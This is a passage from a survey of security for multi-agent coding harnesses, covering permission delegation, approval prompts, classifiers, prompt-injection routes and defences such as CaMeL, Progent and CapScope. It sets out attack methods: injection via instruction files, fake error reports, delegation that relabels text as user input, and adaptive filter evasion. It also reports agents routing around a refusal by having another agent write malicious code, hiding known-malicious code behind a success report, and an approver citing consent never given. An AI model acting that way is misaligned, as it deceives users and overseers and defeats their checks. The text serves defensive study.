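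The last row shows why limiting a subagent to its role's rights is not enough. If the researcher could post to the tracker, the lead coder could get around its own restriction by starting a researcher. The intersection also has to account for the files and addresses each right covers. If the parent may edit only `src` and the tester role may edit only `tests`, a tester it starts should not be able to edit either folder. A harness that compared only tool names would find an edit tool on both lists and might allow the edits.

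Suppose the researcher reads a web page with a hidden instruction to run a harmful command. Under the intersection rule, the researcher can't run the command because it has no shell. Under full inheritance it has one, so whoever wrote the page can use the lead coder's permissions without having any of their own.

Security researchers call a program a confused deputy when it uses a right it holds at the request of a user who lacks that right. *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) defines this with a user U, a deputy D and a right r over an object o, where (o, r) ∉ Priv(U) and (o, r) ∈ Priv(D). D exercises r because of a request from U. In the classic example, a compiler had permission to write usage statistics to a protected system folder. A user named the billing file in that folder as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote it. Hardy's 1988 account describes a program that "serves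 two masters and carries some authority from each", and *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) applies that account to coding harnesses.

A team of agents can lose a restriction during delegation. In an example from *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a user asks an orchestrator to summarize the invoices in an inbox. One message contains a payment request, which the orchestrator passes to a finance subagent without mentioning that the task was read-only. The payment service receives a valid credential and cannot detect that the user never authorized a payment. If the system had limited the subagent to permissions that the original task also allowed, the subagent would have been read-only too.

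Even with intersection, the researcher in the table can both read the project and fetch web pages, so a hostile page could instruct it to send project files to an outside address. The researcher could also pass the harmful instruction back to the lead coder, which does have a shell. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies such requests to an agent with more access as confused-deputy failures. It adds that in long chains of delegation, withdrawing a permission must interrupt agents already at work, because a check at the start of the task would miss the change.

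*Subjects, Not Authors* (2026) points out that a parent can also pass restricted data to a subagent by looking it up and pasting it into the subagent's prompt. Narrowing the subagent's rights limits what it can obtain for itself, but not what its parent tells it. Capability systems, which tie each right to a particular object, address part of the problem.

### How well people review requests

In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (2026), Wang, Li and Tian found that 15 of 21 production agent systems ask people to approve actions while the agent works. They argue that people know what they want better than a model can infer from a short request. They acknowledge that repeated prompts can turn users into "OK-button machines", and that choosing "always allow" gradually expands what an agent can do.

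The evidence for approval fatigue is reasonable but mostly indirect. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) cites Anthropic's figure that users approve 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts. That number alone doesn't show carelessness, since most of the requests may have been harmless. In a user study in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants said they read prompts carefully, and 13 used "Always Allow" just to dismiss them. The sample is small and the answers are self-reported, but they suggest inattention.

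*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that gaps in user review contributed to 105. Of these, 80 involved auto-approved actions and 31 involved prompts that gave the user too little information, with some reports in both groups. For example, a prompt to run a setup script does not show what the script will delete. Because the study covers only reported failures, it can't show how often approval works.

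Users who turn on auto-approve can still be paying attention. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turn on automatic approval more often than others but also interrupt the agent more often. Some of them may have replaced individual approval prompts with general supervision, which could work in a single session but seems harder with several subagents in the background.

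Attentive users also make mistakes, because the approval prompt may leave out information they need. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, give the example of a user who lets an agent send summary totals, but not raw invoice data, to an auditor. The agent puts raw data in a file, then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted, and only the file's history shows that the action is forbidden.

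To test better prompts, Hossain and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe, and used a different interface for each group of 20:

| Information in the prompt | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact action, user's original limits and full event log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
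| Same facts, organized around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Whether the consequence-based prompt was better than the log is uncertain, because the 95% interval for the adjusted difference of 7.9 percentage points includes zero. The tasks involved email, documents and purchasing, with one agent making the requests. Developers who get dozens of mostly harmless prompts in an afternoon would probably be less careful than volunteers who face 12, so error rates may be higher in coding.

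### Who is responsible for a misleading prompt

*GhostApproval*, by the security firm Wiz, documents 2026 tests in which approval dialogs in several coding assistants misdescribed the action the user was approving. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *GhostApproval Flaw Hits Six Major AI Coding Assistants*, Wiz's researchers argued that this defeats informed consent because users cannot judge an edit whose real target they cannot see. They want vendors to determine the real target before asking for approval and to flag any write outside the project.

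Amazon, Google and Cursor treated the finding as a vulnerability and fixed it. But Anthropic replied that the scenario was "outside our threat model" because a user who trusts a directory and then approves an edit is responsible for that decision. It later said that it had added a relevant warning to Claude Code after an internal review, shortly before Wiz sent its report.

Wiz has the better case on whether the user meaningfully approved the edit. Anthropic's argument relies on that approval, which means little if the dialog names the wrong file. Anthropic is right, though, that no harness can protect users from every project they choose to trust.

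### Classifiers and observed effects

Automated approval removes the interruptions. In auto mode, Claude Code uses a classifier to check shell commands in two stages. The classifier can read the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tools' output. Excluding this output should make it harder for injected text to influence the classifier, but it also removes evidence. Wu and colleagues cite Anthropic's own estimate that the classifier misses 17% of real actions in which an agent oversteps its task.

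Wang, Li and Tian object that a language model guarding another language model may be vulnerable to the same injection. Hermes and Codex reduce this risk somewhat by combining a model with fixed rules. A more basic problem is that a command's text may not reveal its effect. `make clean && make` could remove temporary files in one project and source code in another, depending on the Makefile.

Wu and colleagues built Caper to judge commands by their effects instead. Before each shell command, Caper snapshots the agent's container. It then runs the command in the container with network access disabled, records the system calls and holds back the output. It condenses the record into a short report of changed files, reads of protected files, attempted connections and output. A separate language model compares the report with the user's task. If the model allows the command, Caper keeps the changes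 and releases the output to the agent. If the model blocks it, Caper restores the snapshot and gives the agent a reason, so the agent can try a safer method.

The researchers ran one agent per task, using GLM-5.3-Flash, on two sets of tests. SABER has 682 tasks in which harm can come from injected instructions, the agent's mistakes or a risky request by the user, so its harm rate covers more than successful attacks. YoloFS-Ext, which Wu and colleagues extended from earlier tests, has 102 tasks in which an ordinary-looking tool secretly damages files. Each task has a "safe twin" with the same request and command but a harmless tool, so blocking the twin is always a mistake.

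| Approval method | Harm, SABER | Safe completion, SABER | Harm, YoloFS-Ext | Safe twins blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.7% | 57.4% | 71.6% | Not applicable |
| CARE (rules, with a model for unclear cases) | 15.0% | 47.9% | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code auto mode | 14.8% | 44.0% | 62.7% | 3.9% |
| Caper inside Claude Code | 10.0% | 45.5% | 6.9% | 2.0% |
| Caper | 6.7% | 48.6% | 7.8% | 1.0% |

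The two Claude Code rows give the fairest comparison because they use the same harness, agent and approver model. Caper made a modest difference on SABER and a very large one on YoloFS-Ext. The YoloFS-Ext result is less surprising because that benchmark puts the harm where text-based approvers cannot detect it.

Further tests on YoloFS-Ext suggest that the observed effects caused the improvement. Without the report, the same approver blocked 61.8% of the safe twins. When a model predicted the effects from the command and its files, harm fell to 3.9%, but the approver still blocked 61.8% of the twins. An approver given only the command and the report did better than the full version, with 1.0% harm and no false blocks. The rest of the conversation may have made the full version more lenient, though each system ran each task only once.

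Caper's median approval time was 3.2 seconds, about the same as for the approver without the report. Caper covers only shell commands, and it can't undo anything that leaves the container. A program could be harmless during the observed run and cause harm later, and neither set of tests included an attacker who adapted to Caper. In a team that shares one workspace, restoring a snapshot could presumably erase work that another agent did in the meantime, so each agent would need its own container, or the agents would have to take turns.

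### Testing whether instructions ask for too much

Each approval covers one action, but some requests for excessive access come from a file the agent reads when it starts. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tests instruction files such as AGENTS.md, which tell coding agents how to work in a repository. The paper calls these files "rules", but they contain requests to the agent, whereas a harness enforces permission rules.

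Aletheia checks whether an agent can finish a task without each permission that the file requests. In one example, a developer asks for a new name for a function, and the instruction file tells the agent to upload an archive first. Aletheia proceeds as follows:

1. A language model translates the upload instruction into three permissions: read the archive, run the transfer program and connect to the outside server.
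2. Aletheia runs the task in a sandbox that grants all three.
3. It restores the project and repeats the task three times, each time without one of the permissions. It also checks that no remaining permission still gives the same access.
4. It runs the same functional tests on every result. If the code passes both with and without a permission, the task didn't need that permission, and Aletheia flags the file as suspicious.

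The functional tests must be independent of the instruction file. Otherwise the file could define the upload as part of the task, and the tests would then require it.

Shi and colleagues tested Aletheia on 314 files with injected instructions and 85 harmless files. It flagged all 314 attacks and wrongly flagged 3 of the harmless files (3.5%). Each check took 44 seconds and cost $0.22 on average, which seems affordable if it runs only when a repository's instructions change, but too slow for every action.

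The result depends on the task. Permission to publish a package is unnecessary for renaming a function but essential for a release, so a file that covers both jobs could look suspicious if the test included only the first. Testing permissions one at a time can also mislead when either of two permissions would be enough, because each looks unnecessary while the other is present. Aletheia checks for surplus access, so it would probably miss an instruction to put a flaw in code that the agent has to edit.

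## How prompt injection spreads between agents

An indirect prompt injection can sit in almost anything a coding agent reads, including instruction files such as AGENTS.md. In a team of agents, the agent that reads the injection may not be the one that takes the harmful action.

### Why models confuse data with instructions

A language model receives instructions and data as a single sequence of text and chooses its next action based on all of it. By contrast, a well-written database program sends its query separately from data such as a customer's name, so the database never runs the name as a command.

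The sequence does contain labels. He, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Context Gets Root*, sort the message types of the main model providers into three levels of authority:

tool < user < system-effective

The tool level contains files, web pages and command output that a tool returns. The user level contains requests, and the system-effective level contains system prompts and other text that can constrain a request. Developers train models to prioritize the system-effective level over the user level, and the user level over the tool level, an approach called the instruction hierarchy. Ordinary training data has a similar effect because the assistant follows the system prompt in most recorded conversations.

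This training makes a model less likely to obey instructions in a tool result, but nothing enforces the order of priority the way an operating system enforces a file permission. The model also can't ignore tool results. A line in a project's documentation such as "run the migration before the tests" is both a fact about the project and an instruction. An agent that disregarded every such line couldn't do its job. Whether it should follow a particular line depends on who wrote it and what the user wants.

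The AI Now Institute regards vulnerability to prompt injection as inherent in the architecture of current models. Large public tests support a slightly weaker claim, because attacks succeeded against every model tested but far less often against some than others.

### Entry routes in coding work

Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants*, catalogue the ways in which hostile text can reach a coding agent. The main ones are:

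| Route | Who can put text there | Why the agent reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Repository files | Contributors, and authors of code that the project depends on | It has to understand the code before changing it |
| Issues and pull requests | On a public project, often anyone with an account | They describe the bug or the proposed change |
| Instruction files | Anyone whose contribution the project accepts | The harness loads them as guidance |
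| Tool descriptions | The publisher of an MCP server or extension | It needs them to choose a tool |
| Tool results | Outside services, or programs that print text from elsewhere | It needs them to choose the next step |
| Web pages | Site owners, and people who post on the site | It looks up documentation and error messages |
| Stored memory | Earlier sessions that saved hostile text | The harness brings it back in later sessions |

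The way text reaches an agent affects how much authority it has. According to He and colleagues, a README that an agent opens with a file tool enters at the tool level, while text that the harness loads itself, such as an instruction file, can enter at the user or system-effective level. Someone who changes an instruction file may therefore have more influence over the agent than someone who changes the README next to it.

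A publisher can also change a tool, including its description, after the user has approved it. Outsiders can use GitHub issues to gain access to private material. In one case that Maloyan and Namiot describe, an issue led an agent to retrieve data from private repositories through GitHub's MCP server, because the access token also covered those repositories. In another, injected text caused GitHub Copilot to change its own settings so that later actions ran without confirmation. Microsoft fixed that flaw in August 2025.

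*The Summer of Johann* (Willison, 2025) lists Codex, Claude Code, OpenHands and Cursor among the tools in which the researcher Johann Rehberger documented prompt injection problems in the summer of 2025, at a rate of one report a day.

*AutoRedClaw* (2026) reports more recent measurements, apparently with one agent per test. It ran 30 cases of ordinary injection, in which the hostile text and the harm occur in the same session. Attacks succeeded in seven cases (23.3%) against Codex with GPT-5.4 and five (16.7%) against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5, a difference too small to rank the two. Task utility differed much more, at 70.0% for Codex and 36.7% for Claude Code.

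The same work tested attacks that persist in instruction and memory files. With Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the model, attacks through AGENTS.md got the agent to carry out the attacker's action in 86.7% of cases in OpenClaw, a general-purpose agent harness, compared with 13.3% for attacks through CLAUDE.md in Claude Code. The cases may not have matched exactly, but a gap this large suggests that the harness matters as well as the model. Attacks through OpenClaw's memory file succeeded in 43.3% to 93.3% of cases, depending on the model.

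### From one agent's report to another agent's command

Suppose a user asks a team to find out why a library won't install. The team has a researcher that can read the web but has no shell, an orchestrator, and a coder with a shell. An injection could pass through it as follows:

1. The researcher reads a hostile web page. The harness labels the page as a tool result.
2. The researcher writes a report that repeats a false claim from the page, in its own words, as a finding about how to install the library.
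3. The orchestrator treats the report as the work of a trusted colleague and adds the false step to its plan.
4. The orchestrator gives that step to the coder as a task. The harness labels the task as a user message.
5. The coder runs the command.

The agent that saw the suspicious page couldn't run anything, and the agent that ran the command never saw the page.

He and colleagues describe the change of label formally. Let P(c) be the level at which a piece of text c first enters the system, and P_har(c) the level that the harness gives it in a later context. The text has gained authority if

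P_har(c) > P(c)

In the example, the false claim enters at the tool level but reaches the coder mislabeled as user-level input. The coder's model can therefore apply the instruction hierarchy perfectly and still obey the attacker.

One test used Codex with GPT-5.5 and a repository that contained a server with an obvious backdoor. The repository also contained text with instructions to start the server. When the main agent handled the request itself, it inspected the code and refused. When it passed the request to a subagent, the subagent started the server. An automatic permission reviewer rated the action as high risk but approved it, citing explicit agreement that the user had never given.

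Across six coding harnesses that run a main agent and subagents, He and colleagues achieved all 13 of their attack objectives, from stealing data to running hostile code. They also achieved all 13 in the three harnesses with automatic permission review: Codex, Claude Code and Qwen Code. Once the hostile text had reached the user level, the average success rate was 97.3%, which excludes attempts that failed earlier. Attempts to reach the system-effective level succeeded 80.3% of the time on average.

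These results show a weakness in Claude Code's auto mode. Its classifier doesn't receive tool output directly, but an agent that delegates a task can pass that output on as a user message, which the classifier does receive. Tracking the original source of each piece of text, even through delegation, would address the cause more directly than a stricter reviewer.

### The control-flow hijacking experiments

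The most detailed test of hijacking in multi-agent frameworks is older. Triedman, Jha and Shmatikov (2025), in *Multi-Agent Systems Execute Arbitrary Malicious Code*, describe a run as a chain of agent actions. A hijack is a document d′ that replaces the rest of the chain with actions that the attacker chose:

A₁ → A₂ → … → Aₙ(d′) → attacker's actions

The malicious documents imitated error reports. Orchestrators use such reports to decide what to try next, so a false one can make running hostile code look like the way to fix a problem.

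They tested three frameworks with few changes to the defaults:

- **AutoGen** ran the agents of Microsoft's Magentic-One team: a file reader, a web browser, a coder and a code executor. Triedman and colleagues tried three ways of coordinating them. The Magentic-One orchestrator chooses the next agent and keeps a record of progress, Selector chooses without such a record, and Round-Robin calls the agents in a fixed order.
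- **CrewAI** ran with its default orchestrator.
- **MetaGPT** ran its Data Interpreter, which executes code in a notebook. This is a different system from MetaGPT's role pipeline, so the results may not apply to that pipeline.

The tests used GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Flash, though the Gemini models didn't work in CrewAI. In the main test, the user asked the system to look at a web page, and the attacker tried to make it run a program that would give the attacker remote control of the machine. The researchers altered the code executor to record the attempt instead of running the program. Each model's result should cover 60 runs, with ten runs for each combination of two wordings of the user's request and three kinds of false error.

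| System | GPT-4o | GPT-4o mini | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Ordinary injection | Direct request |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoGen, Magentic-One | 58% | 88% | 88% | 33% | 0% | 26% |
| AutoGen, Selector | 65% | 98% | 78% | 38% | Not reported | 1% |
| AutoGen, Round-Robin | 73% | 100% | 73% | 60% | 1% | 6% |
| CrewAI | 62% | 43% | Not tested | Not tested | 0% | 0% |
| MetaGPT, Data Interpreter | 90% | 88% | 14% | 2% | 0% | 50% |

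The last two columns are baselines. Ordinary injection used three templates from earlier work, and in the direct request the user openly asked for the malicious action. CrewAI's baselines cover only GPT-4o. Triedman and colleagues report average hijack results of 45% to 64%, but their averages for AutoGen and MetaGPT don't match the individual results. For instance, the four Magentic-One figures average 67%, while the published average is 58%.

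Round-Robin resisted attacks no better than the other AutoGen orchestrators, although it runs its agents in a fixed order. The attacker didn't have to redirect the task to the code executor, because the executor would get its turn anyway and could see part of what the other agents had written. A fixed order therefore gives little protection if it ends with an agent that runs code.

Success rates varied with the form of the attack. When a hostile file was already on the user's machine, average success rates were 58% to 77% in AutoGen and CrewAI but 3% in MetaGPT. In AutoGen, a single page containing both the false message and the hostile program succeeded about a fifth of the time, and a screenshot of a page succeeded about a third of the time. Attacks also made CrewAI send out a user's personal data, at rates from 3% to 65% depending on the models and the route.

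On the equivalent harmless task, the systems read a benign local file in 96% to 100% of runs and a benign web page in 86% to 100%.

### Why an agent's refusal didn't protect the team

When a user directly asked for the malicious action, GPT-4o refused in 72% of runs and never carried it out. GPT-4o mini refused in 86% and carried it out in 6%. But both models regularly ran the attacker's code after a hijack. The Gemini models never refused the direct request, and they carried it out in around 40% of runs, so the evidence that hijacking gets past refusals comes from the OpenAI models.

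Prompt injection can spread between agents partly because no single agent has to accept the whole harmful request. The file reader only has to report an error, the orchestrator to look for a way around it, and the executor to run a file for the orchestrator. Each step looks like a normal part of the work. Triedman and colleagues call this a confused-deputy problem.

Agents can also treat a refusal as an obstacle to work around. In an AutoGen run, the coder refused to write malicious code. The file reader then wrote some itself, with a comment warning that it was dangerous, and the executor ran it. Persistence is useful when a package server is down, but an orchestrator that treats a safety refusal as another failed attempt will keep looking for an agent that complies.

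In several CrewAI runs, the coding agent recognized the code as malicious and wrote comments about it, but reported only success to the orchestrator, which then ordered the code to run. One AutoGen team executed an attack file even though its assigned task contained no hostile input. After describing a harmless file, the team explored the folder on its own initiative, found the attack file and ran it.

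The near-zero results for ordinary injection are less convincing than the hijack results, because three old templates are a weak test. *AutoRedClaw* found success rates of 16.7% and 23.3% for ordinary injection against much newer models. Hijacking clearly worked better than the three templates, but the experiments don't show whether it works better than a well-designed ordinary injection.

### Tests on newer models

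Newer models have replaced all four that Triedman and colleagues used, and nobody appears to have published a replication of their full experiment on 2026 models. The closest tests for coding work are by He and colleagues, but they used mislabelled messages instead of false errors.

*From Monoliths to Swarms* (Malla and Siby, 2026) provides a cleaner comparison of one agent with several. It compares single-agent and multi-agent versions of a web assistant, both built in CrewAI with the same task, model, tools and browser. One attack, delivered entirely through web pages, caused agents to keep handing a task back to one another until the system failed. It had no effect on the single agent. Against the multi-agent version, it succeeded in 80% of runs on average with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 resisted it and detected it 92% of the time.

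A single agent is unsurprisingly immune to the delegation loop attack, since it has no other agents to delegate to. The attack also wastes time and money rather than running hostile code, but Malla and Siby tested two others, one that steals passwords and one that steals login sessions. For each, at least one combination of model and settings was much more vulnerable with several agents than with one. Resistance depended mostly on the model, and extended reasoning didn't help. Warnings in the prompt cut an attack's success rate from 100% to 8% for one model but made only a modest difference for the others.

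In July 2026, the AI Now Institute demonstrated that hostile text in a third-party library could lead Claude Code and Codex to run an attacker's code. This happened when a user asked the agent to check the library's security while it was in an automatic approval mode. The demonstration used Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8, and Codex with GPT-5.5.

AI Now advises organizations not to use agents in sensitive work such as cyber defence. Eljan Mahammadli of Polygraf AI disagreed in Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic and OpenAI Security Tools Could Fuel Cyber-Attacks, Researchers Warn*. Mahammadli accepts that training can't remove the weakness, but blames set-ups that combine untrusted data, command execution and sensitive access in one process, with only a classifier as a safeguard. His advice to separate these is sound, but the results of He and colleagues show that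 using separate agents is not enough if one can pass the attacker's request to another as though it came from the user.

### What filters can stop

A filter is usually a small classifier that checks text for injected instructions before or after the model processes it. Developers often evaluate filters on a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, tested 12 published defences against adaptive attackers, who change their text in response to the defence. In the automated version, a program proposes an injection, scores the result, modifies the text and tries again. Ten of the defences target prompt injection, including these:

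| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Protect AI, PromptGuard and Model Armor | Filters | Above 90% for each |
| PIGuard | Filter | 71% |
| Spotlighting | Marks which text the model should trust | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the outside text | Above 95% |
| MELON | Runs the model a second time without the user's request and compares its actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knows the design |
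| MetaSecAlign | A model trained to resist injection | 96% |

The success rate of fixed attacks was as low as 1% against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and 2% against MetaSecAlign. On a selected set of cases, the automated search for attacks succeeded 69% of the time, while the human participants together succeeded in every case.

These tests were demanding because the attackers had a lot of computing power and, when attacking filters, could see the detector's confidence score. An attacker who files a bug report can't see that score on the victim's machine, but can often install the same harness and practise on it. The tests also used single models or agents, and the benchmarks varied, so the percentages can't be used to rank the defences. Nasr and colleagues still consider filters worth having against unsophisticated attacks.

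A team of agents raises the additional question of where to put the filter. If it checks only text from outside, it never sees what the researcher writes to the orchestrator. Paul and Nandy (2026), in *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, tested a team of six agents that analysed financial documents. They used GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, all now superseded, and reported the highest rate among the three models for each attack:

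| Defence | Injection through tool output | Injection through messages between agents |
|---|---|---|
| Warnings in system prompts | 43% | 31% |
| Filters at every agent boundary | 9.5% | 31% |
| Signed messages with a record of origin | 43% | 2.8% |
| Both of these, narrower tool rights and a monitor for unusual messages | 4.6% | 1.2% |

It is unclear why filters at every boundary didn't lower the success rate of attacks in messages between agents, since they should have caught at least a few. Signatures worked surprisingly well, given that a signature only proves which agent sent a message. If a hostile page misleads the researcher agent, the agent's report still carries a valid signature. The record of origin may have stopped more of these attacks than the signatures did. The attacks didn't adapt to the finished defences, so the combined figures are probably too optimistic.

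### How far training helps

Training may still be useful even though MetaSecAlign failed. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack single agents built on 13 models. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and was 2.51% across all models in the coding scenarios. Besides causing a harmful action, an attack usually had to leave no sign in the agent's final answer to count as a success, so these rates exclude some harmful actions that a user might have noticed.

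When Dziemian and colleagues replayed 2,679 successful attacks against all the models, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro, 16% on its successor, Gemini 3 Pro, and 2.5% on Claude Opus 4.5. Capability alone doesn't explain such differences, since attacks succeeded at very different rates on models with similar scores on a hard science test. The researchers attribute more of the variation to the model family and how its developer trained it. SecAlign-70B, which Meta trained to resist injection, was in the group of openly available models that were generally easier to attack.

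A low rate per attempt still leaves room for a persistent attacker. If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 0.5% chance of success, 200 independent attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success. Real attempts are not independent, but the competition also showed that attackers can succeed by trying repeatedly. Participants found at least one successful attack on Claude Opus 4.5 in 13 of 37 scenarios. They had more information than most real attackers, including the preceding conversation and the exact action they had to cause. However, the competition's success rates count every exploratory attempt, which is one reason they are much lower than the rates in *AutoRedClaw*.

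Developers' own figures are hard to compare with these. Maloyan and Namiot cite Anthropic's report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet blocked 88% of injections, but that model is long superseded and the test was Anthropic's own. The competition is more informative about recent models, though developers were involved in it too. The paper's co-authors include employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and staff from the British and American government AI institutes.

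Developers also fix individual attack routes. eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* covers flaws presented at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 that let attackers run code or steal credentials through Claude Code, Gemini CLI or Codex. All three companies released mitigations, and Google changed how Gemini CLI decides what to trust when no user is present. Such a change can close a route for every model the harness runs, whereas better training only makes attacks less likely to succeed. Dziemian and colleagues therefore recommend designs that prevent untrusted text from influencing an agent's next action.

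## Designs that limit the damage a misled agent can do

Several research designs assume that an injection will sometimes get past training and filters. They use ordinary program code outside the model to check each action, rather than trying to recognize hostile text. Nothing the agent reads can loosen the limits this code enforces. A misled agent may still request a harmful action, but the code blocks it.

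Ordinary permission rules also block actions, but they usually apply to a whole project. These designs set limits for the current task, or track where the data used in an action came from.

### CaMeL: planning before reading

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues presented in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), separates planning from reading untrusted text. It works as follows:

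1. A language model, the planner, sees the user's request and the available tools, but no files, web pages or tool results. It writes a short program that calls the tools.
2. An interpreter runs the program. When the program needs something from untrusted text, such as a date in an email, it passes the text to a second model. This model has no tools and can only return a value.
3. The interpreter labels each value with its sources. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
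4. Before each tool call, fixed code compares the labels with a security policy and decides whether the call may go ahead.

The planner never reads the untrusted text, so an injection can't add a step to the program. It could still change a value that a legitimate step uses, which is why CaMeL also needs the labels. With S(x) for the sources of a value x, a value computed from x and y has the sources:

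S(f(x, y)) = S(x) ∪ S(y)

### A README that tries to redirect an upload

Suppose a user asks an agent to write a release note based on the README, build the package and upload both to `packages.example.com`. An attacker has added a line to the README to claim that uploads now go to a different server. An ordinary agent reads that line in the same context as the user's request and may treat it as true.

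CaMeL's planner hasn't seen the README. In simplified form, it might write this program:

```python
readme  = read_file("README.md")
note    = reader("Write a release note from this text", readme)
package = build_package()
upload([package, note], server="packages.example.com")
```

The second model, called `reader` here, may believe the false line, but it can't upload anything. The worst it can do is put the wrong address in the release note. Before the upload, the interpreter checks a policy such as:

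S(server) ⊆ {user}

The server's address came from the user's request, so the upload goes to the right place.

Now suppose the user asks the agent to upload the package to "the server named in the README". The planner has to include a step that extracts the address, and the second model may return the attacker's. Separating the planner from the README doesn't prevent this, because the program's steps are still right and only the address is wrong. But the address carries the README's label, so the policy check blocks the upload unless the user confirms it.

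In both versions, the release note may still contain the false address, and a reader could act on it. CaMeL controls which actions happen and which data they use, but it doesn't ensure that the second model's text is true.

Li, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDyn*, credit CaMeL with near-zero attack success and high task utility on AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent does everyday jobs such as banking, travel booking and office work while attackers inject text to redirect it. Debenedetti and colleagues report that CaMeL uses about 2.8 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes) as an ordinary agent. These results don't come from programming work, and Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev (2026), in *Authority Is Not a String*, note that the CaMeL tests covered web and email agents.

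### Progent: a policy for each task

Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, keep the ordinary agent loop and put a check between the agent and its tools. A language model writes a policy from the user's request before the agent reads anything else. For the upload, the policy could be:

```text
allow read_file      when path == "README.md"
allow build_package
allow upload         when server == "packages.example.com"
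```

Progent blocks any call that no rule allows. If the README leads the agent to try uploading to another server, the agent gets an error message and can continue with the original task. A policy can also contain rules that forbid calls, and these take priority over rules that allow them.

Some tasks only reveal what they need along the way, so Progent can update its policy after a tool call. A model first decides whether an update might be needed, without seeing the tool's result. If so, it reads the result and proposes a new policy P′ to replace the current policy P. With A(P) for the set of calls that P allows, Progent accepts the change automatically only if:

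A(P′) ⊆ A(P)

An SMT solver, a program that determines whether logical conditions can be satisfied, checks this for all possible arguments. Any other change is an expansion and needs approval from a person or a setting chosen in advance. If the README misled the policy model into adding the attacker's server, the solver would detect the expansion.

On AgentDojo, Progent cut the success rate of attacks on one GPT-4o agent from 39.9% to 1.0%. On ASB, another benchmark of injection attacks, it cut the rate from 70.3% to 3.9%. Task utility stayed about the same on both. About 6% of policy updates were expansions, so a person would not have to approve many. The paper apparently doesn't measure the extra time or tokens Progent uses.

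Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically in these tests to imitate a careless user. The solver therefore didn't stop any attacks, and the protection came from the policy model's choices. The initial policy without updates lowered attack success on AgentDojo to 2.5%. Human review of the initial policy and every expansion lowered it to zero, though this assumed a security-conscious reviewer.

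*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) objects that Progent still depends on a language model to filter out malicious instructions when it updates the policy. The solver is a good answer to this objection if someone refuses the bad expansions, but not if a setting approves every expansion automatically. Automatically denying every expansion gave better protection than automatic approval, but it also prevents the agent from getting a tool that the first policy left out by mistake.

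Progent's one multi-agent test used AutoGen to run a coordinator and six specialists on the AgentDojo tasks, with a single policy for the whole team. Progent stopped more than 95% of the attacks that had succeeded without it, and utility was similar. The specialists handled jobs such as payments and travel, so the test doesn't show how well a shared policy works when agents edit and run code.

### CapScope: separate grants for each agent

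In a coding team, one agent often needs a permission that would be dangerous for another to have. Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev give the example of a test suite that prints a claim that a signing key has changed, with an instruction to put a new key, which the attacker knows, in an ordinary source file. A rule against editing password files wouldn't block this edit, and a policy for the whole task can't forbid editing source code when the task is to fix a bug.

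The CapScope harness gives each agent its own set of capabilities. A capability combines a type of action (read, write or execute) with a scope, such as files under `src` or commands that begin with `pytest`. The agent that runs the tests can execute `pytest` but can't write files, so it can't plant the key. The agent that repairs the code can write to `src`.

Before any agent reads the repository's contents, a separate model call sees the user's request and the names of the project's files. It predicts what the task will need. Ordinary code then validates the prediction and freezes it as a ceiling on the whole task. When the orchestrator starts a subagent, it proposes a set of capabilities C′, and CapScope may add some that the role requires. The subagent receives only those that fit under the ceiling D:

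C″ = {c′ ∈ C′ | some c in D covers everything c′ allows}

The capabilities are stored outside the models' context, and CapScope checks them before every tool call. A later injection can't raise the ceiling.

Bouras and colleagues tested CapScope with an orchestrator and three subagents, which ran the tests, repaired the code and verified the result. All the agents used qwen3.5-flash. The experiment covered five small Python repairs, with the injection in a README, AGENTS.md, a skill file, a source comment or test output. The attacker wanted an action that could be legitimate in other maintenance work, such as running a project utility. Each row covers 75 runs:

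| Control | Attacks executed | Repairs completed | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 47 (63%) | 72 (96%) | 145 s |
| Fixed rules against familiar dangers | 46 (61%) | 70 (93%) | 140 s |
| One policy for the task, shared by all agents | 33 (44%) | 68 (91%) | 194 s |
| CapScope | 3 (4%) | 68 (91%) | 316 s |

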